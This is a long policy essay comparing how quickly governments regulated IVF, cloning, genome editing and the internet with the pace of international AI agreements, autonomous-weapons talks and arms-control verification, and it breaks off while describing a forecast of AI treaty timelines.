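Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England on 25 July 1978. IVF gave researchers human embryos to study, which raised the question of how long they should be allowed to keep them alive. In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the issues. In its July 1984 report, the committee recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. At about 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's main axis, and soon afterwards it can no longer split into twins.

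Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990, and the new regulator, the HFEA, began work the following August. The report came six years after the first birth, the Act just over twelve years after it, and a working regulator thirteen years after it. The Act came more than 21 years after Robert Edwards and colleagues reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory.

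In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists partly filled the gap by setting up a voluntary authority that inspected clinics and approved research under rules like Warnock's.

A law passed sooner might have been very different. In February 1985, members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned for the research to continue. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a team in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. Members then voted 364 to 193 to allow research. Opponents of embryo research may regret the delay, but it gave legislators much better information about what the research could do.

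The Act has lasted 36 years, with a major revision in 2008. Every IVF clinic and embryo research project in Britain needs a licence, and breaking the main prohibitions is a crime. The United States, whose first IVF baby was born in 1981, still has no comparable federal law.

The Act has weaknesses too. The HFEA has little power over the "add-ons" that clinics sell alongside IVF, many of which lack good evidence. The Act also does not clearly cover embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, so in 2024 British researchers wrote a voluntary code for them. For 26 years nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the lab long enough to approach the 14-day limit. Two teams came close in 2016, and in 2024 the HFEA supported extending the limit to 28 days.

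### Cloning: a treaty within eleven months

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe, which then had 40 member countries, opened a protocol banning the cloning of human beings for signature on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the announcement. The protocol entered into force in March 2001, once five countries had ratified it.

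Governments could agree so quickly because few people wanted to clone a baby and nobody was selling the service. They could also add the ban to an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine, which had opened for signature in April 1997.

No one is known to have cloned a human baby since. The protocol is only part of the reason, because cloning was also inefficient and dangerous. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to produce Dolly. The protocol's membership is also limited. Neither Britain nor Germany has joined, although both prohibit reproductive cloning in their own laws. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations in 2001, but governments could not agree on whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The US Congress never passed a ban on human cloning.

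Dolly also exposed a problem in Britain's 1990 Act, which defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Dolly's creators had not fertilised the egg, and in November 2001 a court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made in this way. Parliament passed a ban on reproductive cloning 19 days later. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 Act had covered such embryos.

### Genome editing: old bans and a new crime

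In June 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, could cut DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR soon made editing genes much cheaper and easier. A person whose genes were edited as an embryo can pass the changes on to their children, whereas a patient whose blood cells were edited cannot.

Ordinary medicines law already covered treatments whose genetic changes are not inherited. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Several countries had also banned heritable changes long before they were practical. Britain's 1990 Act forbade licences for altering the genetic structure of an embryo's cells, and the Council of Europe's 1997 convention prohibits changes intended to pass to descendants. The British ban came about 22 years before CRISPR, a lag of minus 22 years, and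 it counts as anticipation because the Act named the capability itself.

In 2003 China's health ministry told fertility clinics not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the rules set no specific criminal penalty. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Informal pressure, which had worked in 1974, did not stop him. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected, but none had made them public.

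A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. A year later China made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The law took effect in March 2021, 27 months after He's announcement and almost nine years after the CRISPR paper. A broader Chinese regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies took effect in May 2026.

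Most other countries have relied on existing bans. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly allowed it. Cobb notes that international summits have also opposed the practice, most recently in 2023. Yet the 300 people who met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary did not debate human genetic engineering.

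The American restriction is less secure than a permanent statute because it lapses unless Congress renews it. Since December 2015, Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to stop the FDA from considering trials of heritable editing. In 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, and scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on its use. A company that wanted to go further could look for a country with no ban, as Cline did when he went abroad to treat his patients in 1980.

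## The internet: light early rules and late general ones

The internet has at least three starting points, whereas genetic engineering has a fairly clear one in a few experiments of the early 1970s. ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, carried its first message in October 1969. Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist, announced the World Wide Web to the public in August 1991. Mass social media arrived in the mid-2000s, and Facebook's launch in February 2004 is a convenient date for it.

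The table shows the number of years from each start until lawmakers adopted a rule or, for treaties, until it entered into force. A minus sign means the rule came before the start.

| Rule | Date | Years from ARPANET | Years from the web | Years from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US federal computer crime law | October 1984 | 15.0 | −6.8 | −19.3 |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | October 1986 | 17.0 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
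| EU Data Protection Directive | October 1995 | 26.0 | 4.2 | −8.3 |
| Section 230 (US) | February 1996 | 26.3 | 4.5 | −8.0 |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US) | October 1998 | 29.0 | 7.2 | −5.3 |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | July 2004 | 34.7 | 12.9 | 0.4 |
| GDPR | April 2016 | 46.5 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | 53.0 | 31.2 | 18.7 |
| UN cybercrime convention | Not yet in force | Over 57 | Over 35 | Over 22 |

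Section 230 became law 26 years after ARPANET began and eight years before Facebook launched, so whether Congress acted late depends on the starting point. ARPANET is a poor starting point for most internet rules, because it linked only four computers at the end of 1969 and the public could not use it. The web's launch is a fairer one for rules on websites and online services, and Facebook's launch is fairer for rules on social media.

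None of the three dates suits computer crime, because people were already breaking into computers over ordinary telephone lines. Congress passed a law against it in 1984, and the House committee report cited *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager dials into a military computer. Congress broadened the law in 1986. Two years later Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of machines, and in 1990 a jury convicted him under the 1986 Act. The Act already covered unauthorised access, so Congress had anticipated this kind of offence. But the wording was vague, and the Supreme Court did not settle even part of the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" until 2021.

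### A fast law that protected companies

Section 230 began with two court cases about libel. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service that did not check its users' messages, like a newsstand, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or should have known about it. Its competitor Prodigy removed offensive messages, so on 24 May 1995 a New York court treated it like a newspaper, which is liable for whatever it prints. Under these rulings, a company was safer if it left its message boards alone.

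Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) dates the House debate on their amendment to 4 August 1995, 72 days after the ruling. President Clinton signed the amendment into law on 8 February 1996, 260 days after the ruling. Congress had taken 381 days to go from the first atomic explosion to a statute on atomic energy.

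The section's two main provisions bar courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and from holding it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. As Cox (2020) describes the principle, people are liable for the illegal content they create, and platforms lose their protection if they help to develop it.

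Section 230 is binding law, because courts have to dismiss the lawsuits it bars. But it puts almost no duties on companies, and nobody can be fined for breaking it. A study that recorded only the dates of internet laws would count it as a quick regulatory response, although its main effect was to limit when courts could hold internet companies liable.

Section 230 was part of the Communications Decency Act, which also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in June 1997, less than 17 months after Congress passed them, because they violated the right to free speech. Section 230's protections are still in force.

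Judges then extended the protection. An unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threats. AOL removed the advertisement after he complained, but a similar one appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL had known about the problem. The ruling gave online services more protection than a newsstand has, and other courts largely followed it.

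### Growth, and a gap that Congress could not close

The case for Section 230 is that it let the industry grow. Prodigy had told the New York court that it could not read every message before posting it, and later services carried far more messages. Without protection, a start-up would have had to check everything or risk being sued over any of it. The companies that came to dominate social media outside China were mostly American.

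This doesn't prove that Section 230 was the cause, since the US also had more venture capital and a large domestic market. Europe is a partial test, because its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protects a host only if the host removes illegal content once it knows about it, much like the newsstand rule. Facebook and YouTube grew there too, so at least large companies could grow under conditional protection, though it may have been harder on small ones.

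ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* doubts that stricter rules in the early years of social media would have helped. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, points out that people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less. They could hardly have settled the question 20 years ago, when they knew less. Vermeer thinks the internet's governance model may suit AI that poses minimal risks, but nobody in 1996 could have predicted which online services would pose minimal risks.

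Critics think Congress missed its chance to regulate the internet. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* blames two decades of self-regulation for invasions of privacy, market concentration and misinformation, and quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal: "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." Section 230 can't account for all of this, because it covers liability for other people's content and never prevented Congress from passing a privacy law or a stronger competition law.

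On content, though, the critics have a good case. Congress has amended Section 230 only twice, in 1998 to make services tell customers about parental controls and in 2018 to allow some lawsuits over sex trafficking. Judges have complained, and one wrote in 2019 that the immunity now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996". CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* explains why reform stalled. In 2015 nearly three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies were good for the country. By 2021 both parties wanted to change the law, but Democrats wanted platforms to remove more harmful material and Republicans wanted them to remove less. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that the later obstacle was political division more than the difficulty of changing the technology.

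Courts have started to narrow the gap by distinguishing what users post from how companies design their products. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who said social media addiction had harmed her mental health, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). In April the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a case about Instagram's design, as Mondaq reported. In August a federal appeals court let thousands of similar lawsuits continue because the companies had appealed too early. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether Section 230 protects them.

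Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement would also impose binding limits on teenagers' use of Meta's platforms. It still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. The states relied on consumer-protection laws and the children's privacy act of 1998, so they needed no new law from Congress, but the agreements came more than 22 years after Facebook's launch.

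### Narrow rules for children and general rules from Europe

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children and to sites that know a user is a child. Many social networks barred children under 13 and asked users for their date of birth, but many children lied. Penalties have become substantial, with TikTok settling for $400 million this year (Fortune, 2026).

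Congress has added little to these early rules. The House passed a children's online safety bill in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure stood in the way. Congress has still not passed a general federal privacy law. According to ITIF, legislators cannot agree on whether people should be able to sue companies themselves or whether a federal law should override state laws.

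Europe passed general rules, though it was slow to regulate social media. The GDPR, which strengthened the 1995 directive, took effect in May 2018. Regulators can impose large fines under it, such as Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, but its effect on conduct is less clear. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors just after the GDPR took effect, but that the reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018.

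The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the conditional protection from liability that dated from 2000, and required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These duties applied from August 2023. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook's launch.

### Fifteen years or five

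*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) contains the literature's only explicit comparison of how quickly AI and an internet-era technology were regulated. It compares how long Europe took to go from principles to regulation for data protection and for AI. The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in September 1980, and the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive 15 years later. The OECD's AI principles came out in May 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

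They concluded that AI was moving towards regulation twice as fast. Their own dates, 15 years against less than two, would make it nearly eight times as fast, and they don't show how they arrived at "twice". They acknowledge that the OECD may have been late on data protection and early on AI, which may be why they chose a cautious figure.

The larger problem is that they compare an adopted law with a proposal. The Commission proposed the Data Protection Directive in 1990, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so it is now possible to compare the two laws at the same stage.

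| From OECD principles to | Data protection | AI | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | About 10 years | 1.9 years | 5 |
| Adoption | 15.1 years | 5.1 years | 3 |
| Application | 18.1 years | 8.5 years | 2 |

The last row uses December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for hiring software are due to apply. If the EU does not postpone them again, "twice as fast" will be about right for a stage that Percy and colleagues did not measure. Some of the Act's rules applied sooner, but the directive also took effect later than its date suggests. Member states had until October 1998 to write it into national law, and the Commission started court proceedings against five for missing the deadline.

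The choice of start event is harder to fix. Work on regulating personal data began before the OECD's privacy guidelines. The OECD had set up an expert panel on data banks in 1969, and Sweden passed a national data protection law in 1973. Six days before the OECD adopted its guidelines, the Council of Europe's ministers adopted a binding data protection treaty, which entered into force in October 1985. Counting to that date, Europe went from principles to binding international rules in five years, the same time as for AI. The 15 years fairly measure how long the EU's own lawmaking took, but they make governments as a whole look slower to regulate computers than they were.

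Percy and colleagues worried that officials in a hurry would overlook alternatives to regulation, and they proposed accreditation schemes for particular industries. Three of the four worked for Playtech, which makes gambling software and would be subject to such regulation, so they had an interest in the answer. They also gave counterexamples, such as the radioactive drinks that companies sold to the public before anyone regulated them.

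### Did data protection law speed up the AI Act?

The AI Act had much more earlier law to build on than the 1995 directive did. The GDPR had already established that the EU could regulate foreign companies serving people in Europe and fine them a percentage of their worldwide turnover. The AI Act does both, with a maximum fine of 7% instead of 4%. The 1995 directive already had a rule on automated decisions, giving people a right not to be judged by a computer alone on matters such as creditworthiness. The AI Act could also leave out most of the subject of personal data because the GDPR already covered it, as Italy's regulator showed by using the GDPR against ChatGPT.

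Earlier law can also delay new legislation. In 1981 the Commission asked member states to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty and said it might propose its own law if they did not. They were slow to ratify, and the Commission waited nine years before proposing one. Nothing similar delayed its AI proposal. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she became the Commission's president in 2019. That promise probably explains the short wait for a proposal at least as well as the GDPR does.

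As a rough check, the time from proposal to adoption was about 63 months for the 1995 directive, 51 for the GDPR, 22 for the Digital Services Act and 38 for the AI Act. Although the GDPR built on the 1995 directive, it still took that long partly because companies lobbied heavily against it. AI law took ten years less than data protection law, and about eight of those years were saved before the Commission had proposed anything.

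The experience of other countries makes the explanation look even weaker. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Brazil passed a similar law in 2018, but neither has a general AI statute. The AI Act also takes much of its structure from European product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to check their goods before selling them. Data protection law probably saved the EU some drafting time, but I would not expect a country to regulate AI quickly just because it has a privacy law.

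### Two cybercrime treaties

Governments have written two general treaties on cybercrime, and only one is in force. The Council of Europe decided in 1997 to negotiate the first, the Budapest Convention, and opened it for signature on 23 November 2001, according to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*. It requires members to criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Thirty countries signed on the first day, including the US, Canada and Japan. It entered into force on 1 July 2004, after five ratifications, and the US joined in 2006.

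The convention had 82 parties by June 2026, almost twice the membership of the Council of Europe. That membership shows that many governments found the convention useful, but it doesn't show that cybercrime fell. Updating the convention has been slow. A protocol on electronic evidence opened for signature in May 2022 and also needs five ratifications to take effect. Four years later, the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed 48 countries that had signed without ratifying and only four that had ratified.

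Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and pressed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one on 24 December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, while the US has not signed. Russia itself had not ratified it when Meduza reported that the government planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026 (*Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*).

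The UN convention's three ratifications in 13 months are not unusually slow, since the Budapest Convention had only two after the same time. However, the UN convention needs eight times as many to take effect. A high threshold gives a treaty broader membership from its first day, but it also lengthens the measured lag even if governments ratify at the same pace.

Some governments already want to expand the UN convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information using AI, and a broader Russian draft that includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. Britain wants governments to show first that the convention and other international agreements leave a real gap. Anjum and Abdalla also think new offences are premature, because the existing text is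 technology-neutral and untested. Governments will discuss whether to negotiate a protocol in January 2027, but they still have not agreed on how outside organisations may take part in the convention's meetings.

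## International agreements on AI and the record of arms control

The only general treaty on AI has one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, while the UN's cybercrime convention has three of the 40 it needs. Nearly all other international agreements on AI are soft law, which is not legally binding.

| Instrument | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Who agreed | Legal force | Leading AI states missing |
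|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | May 2019 | −1,288 | 42 governments | None | China |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 336 | 28 countries and the EU | None | None |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 538 | 10 countries and the EU | None | China |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened September 2024 | 645 | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Binding once in force | China; the US signed but has not ratified |
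| UN scientific panel and dialogue | August 2025 | 1,000 | UN General Assembly | None | None |
| US–China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | About 1,390 | Two governments | None | None |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 1,440 | Nine governments, plus companies | None | US and China |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed November 2026 | 1,461 | Nobody yet | No agreed text | Not yet known |

China has been somewhat more involved than the table suggests. A month after the OECD adopted its principles, G20 leaders, including China's, endorsed a version of them. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research into the risks.

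The Bletchley Declaration came 336 days after ChatGPT's release, and Baruch presented his plan for atomic energy 333 days after the Trinity test. The first international responses were therefore about equally fast, but Baruch proposed an authority with inspectors and penalties, whereas the governments at Bletchley Park mostly agreed to keep meeting.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on AI as "the first-ever international legally binding treaty" on the subject. Countries that join must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not limit how capable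 a model may be.

The convention does not bind anyone yet. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's membership, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty takes effect just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe.

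The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards those three. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European countries that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which also needed five ratifications, is a good comparison. It entered into force 31 months after it opened for signature. If four more countries ratified the AI convention this month, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, also after 31 months. That looks unlikely at the present pace. The AI convention had one ratification after 25 months, compared with four for the Budapest Convention.

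The EU's ratification probably changes little in Europe, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve ratification. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

The treaty was also less of a response to ChatGPT than readers might infer from the 645 days in the table. A Council of Europe committee began studying the idea in 2019, and the negotiators first met in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT's release. The first signatures came 29 months after that meeting.

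### Declarations and summits

President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies on the Canadian list. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

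OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down. They agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

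Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. But some other leading American developers did, so they have made promises to foreign governments in an agreement that their own government has not joined. Those promises could still influence the companies' behavior, but a company that broke one would mainly risk embarrassment.

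The Paris Call followed a similar appeal that autumn. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign that appeal, but seven weeks later it hosted the Paris Call, which involved fewer governments but included the companies.

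In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a channel for dealing with incidents. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), neither side put this in a written statement after the talks.

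That is less than the two countries achieved two years earlier. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the agreement. An unwritten understanding may still restrain two leaders who both want it to, but their successors, and everyone else, will find it harder to know what they promised.

The UN has the broadest membership but the least power over AI developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military AI. The panel assesses evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. Even so, in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

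Britain hopes to bring the US and China into a broader agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris Call that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The US and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could fill the most obvious gap in the Paris Call. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and because the group works by consensus, any member can insist on a weaker text, as happened in the talks on autonomous weapons.

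### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In May 2014 diplomats began to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Twelve and a half years later, they still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

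Their latest attempt ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

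Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a draft text on these weapons was weakened over a week. Early in the week, most countries backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

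The remaining mandate gives a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers it a process without commitment. He seems closer to the truth, since Russia removed the verb that would have started a negotiation. If the experts finish on time, their text will come more than 14 years after the talks began, and countries will still have to adopt and ratify it.

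The consensus rule explains much but not all of the delay. In 1995 members of the same convention agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely. Few governments thought they needed such lasers, whereas several major powers want autonomous weapons, and some are already using AI to choose targets.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did for the ban on cluster munitions. They would probably agree on a text sooner, but without the United States or Russia.

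### The record of 128 arms control agreements

Twelve years without a treaty could be peculiar to autonomous weapons or normal for arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, has built a database that might help show which. It covers 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. In April 2026 about 60 people, from graduate students to arms control professionals, used the data to study AI governance in a two-day online research sprint held by the centre.

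*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts the agreements into four levels by how compliance is checked. At the highest level, an independent body such as the IAEA can inspect. At the second, countries report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and includes nearly 40% of the agreements. One of the paper's headings describes this as 40% of all regulated weapons, which does not follow from a count of agreements.

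On this scale, AI governance looks weak but not unusual. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations have no system for checking compliance. The Council of Europe's convention would rank one level below the top, because its members will have to report on how they carry it out. No international body has the power to inspect an AI developer.

The team also found that 17 agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. The general decline is believable, given how many nuclear treaties have lapsed since 2002, but the exact numbers are less certain. The team's examples of independent verification include the SALT and INF treaties, but the superpowers monitored each other under both, using their own satellites for SALT and their own inspectors for INF. Neither treaty had an independent body like the IAEA. The count of zero for the 2000s is also hard to reconcile with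 a 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, because its five members must accept IAEA inspections.

Wan and colleagues think verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Vulnerability seems to matter more than trust, since countries that fully trusted each other would hardly need inspectors. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study of ten arms control treaties that draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, concludes that trust helps but is not essential, because governments join when a treaty serves their interests. So the rivalry between the United States and China does not rule out an agreement on AI, but each would have to fear the other's AI enough to let outsiders inspect its own.

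A second study, *Signed but Not Sealed* by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examined why countries sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. In its data, 28% of the countries that signed the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons had not ratified it, compared with 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. The team tested whether the gap between signing and ratification depended on the number of verification mechanisms, on procedures for compliance and disputes, or on whether a treaty had two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

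The data suggest that strict terms do not put countries off ratifying, which could be good news for supporters of an AI treaty with inspections. But the data cannot show what would happen if governments signed something much stricter than usual, because negotiators know roughly what their parliaments will accept and usually drop the clauses that would fail. The Baruch Plan, which had some of the most intrusive terms ever proposed, has no ratification gap because nobody signed it.

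Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap better than treaty design does, and they cite the two-thirds majority the US Senate needs to approve treaties. Their explanation fits the US record, but it is based on individual cases and earlier research and was not tested with the database.

Although a pattern can be found in two days, checking the coding of 128 agreements takes longer, as the ratification study shows. It lists 33 countries that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, but its closing note gives 25, based on current UN records. The same note implies that the gap between signing and ratifying the nuclear prohibition treaty is 22%, not 28%. The study also includes the Iran nuclear deal with a gap of 100%, although governments designed that deal so that nobody would have to ratify it. Because a handful of agreements account for most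 of the gap, a few such entries could change the result of a statistical test, and the test could easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

A third study, *Trust but Quantify* by Miars, Riley and colleagues, made less progress on verification. It scored only 31 of the 128 agreements, using six features such as how much access inspectors have and whether inspections are automatic. Readers choose how much weight each feature gets, which changes the ranking. I would treat all three studies as useful first looks at the data and not rely on any of their percentages to within a few points.

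### No median from weapon to treaty

The charts in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* show agreements per decade, withdrawals, and how long countries took to join the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention once they were eligible. These all measure what happens after a treaty exists. The database does not give the typical time from a new weapon to a treaty on it, which would be the most useful figure here.

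To calculate the median wait, someone would have to add a start event for each weapon and decide which treaty ends the wait. For chemical weapons, the choice of treaty changes the wait by more than 70 years. The German army made the first large-scale gas attack in April 1915, and governments signed a ban on using such weapons ten years later. A ban on possessing them entered into force in April 1997, 82 years after the attack. The calculation would also need right-censored cases, meaning weapons that have no treaty yet, such as autonomous weapons. A database of treaties leaves these out by design.

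Bennett's interviews suggest that even counting from the start of negotiations is misleading, because for most treaties officials and experts had already spent years or decades working on definitions and verification methods. They were waiting for the right political moment, which often came after a weapon had caused horrific harm or seemed about to. The 12 years spent on autonomous weapons could therefore turn out to be preparation rather than failure. It is too early to tell, and Bennett chose his ten treaties partly for their success, so his sample leaves out preparation that led nowhere. He also writes that arms control has had mixed success with weapons that have civilian uses or are technologically complex, and both descriptions apply to AI.

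### A forecast of four years

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long it would take to negotiate a much more ambitious AI agreement. Under it, countries including the US and China would ban training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. Inspectors and devices built into AI chips would check compliance, and members would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement.

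Guest's best estimate was four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. This includes time before negotiations, because he counted from what he calls a "risk awareness moment", when political leaders and the public are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. He expected serious talks to begin within months of that moment, if they began at all.

He began with the average negotiating time for five groups of past agreements.

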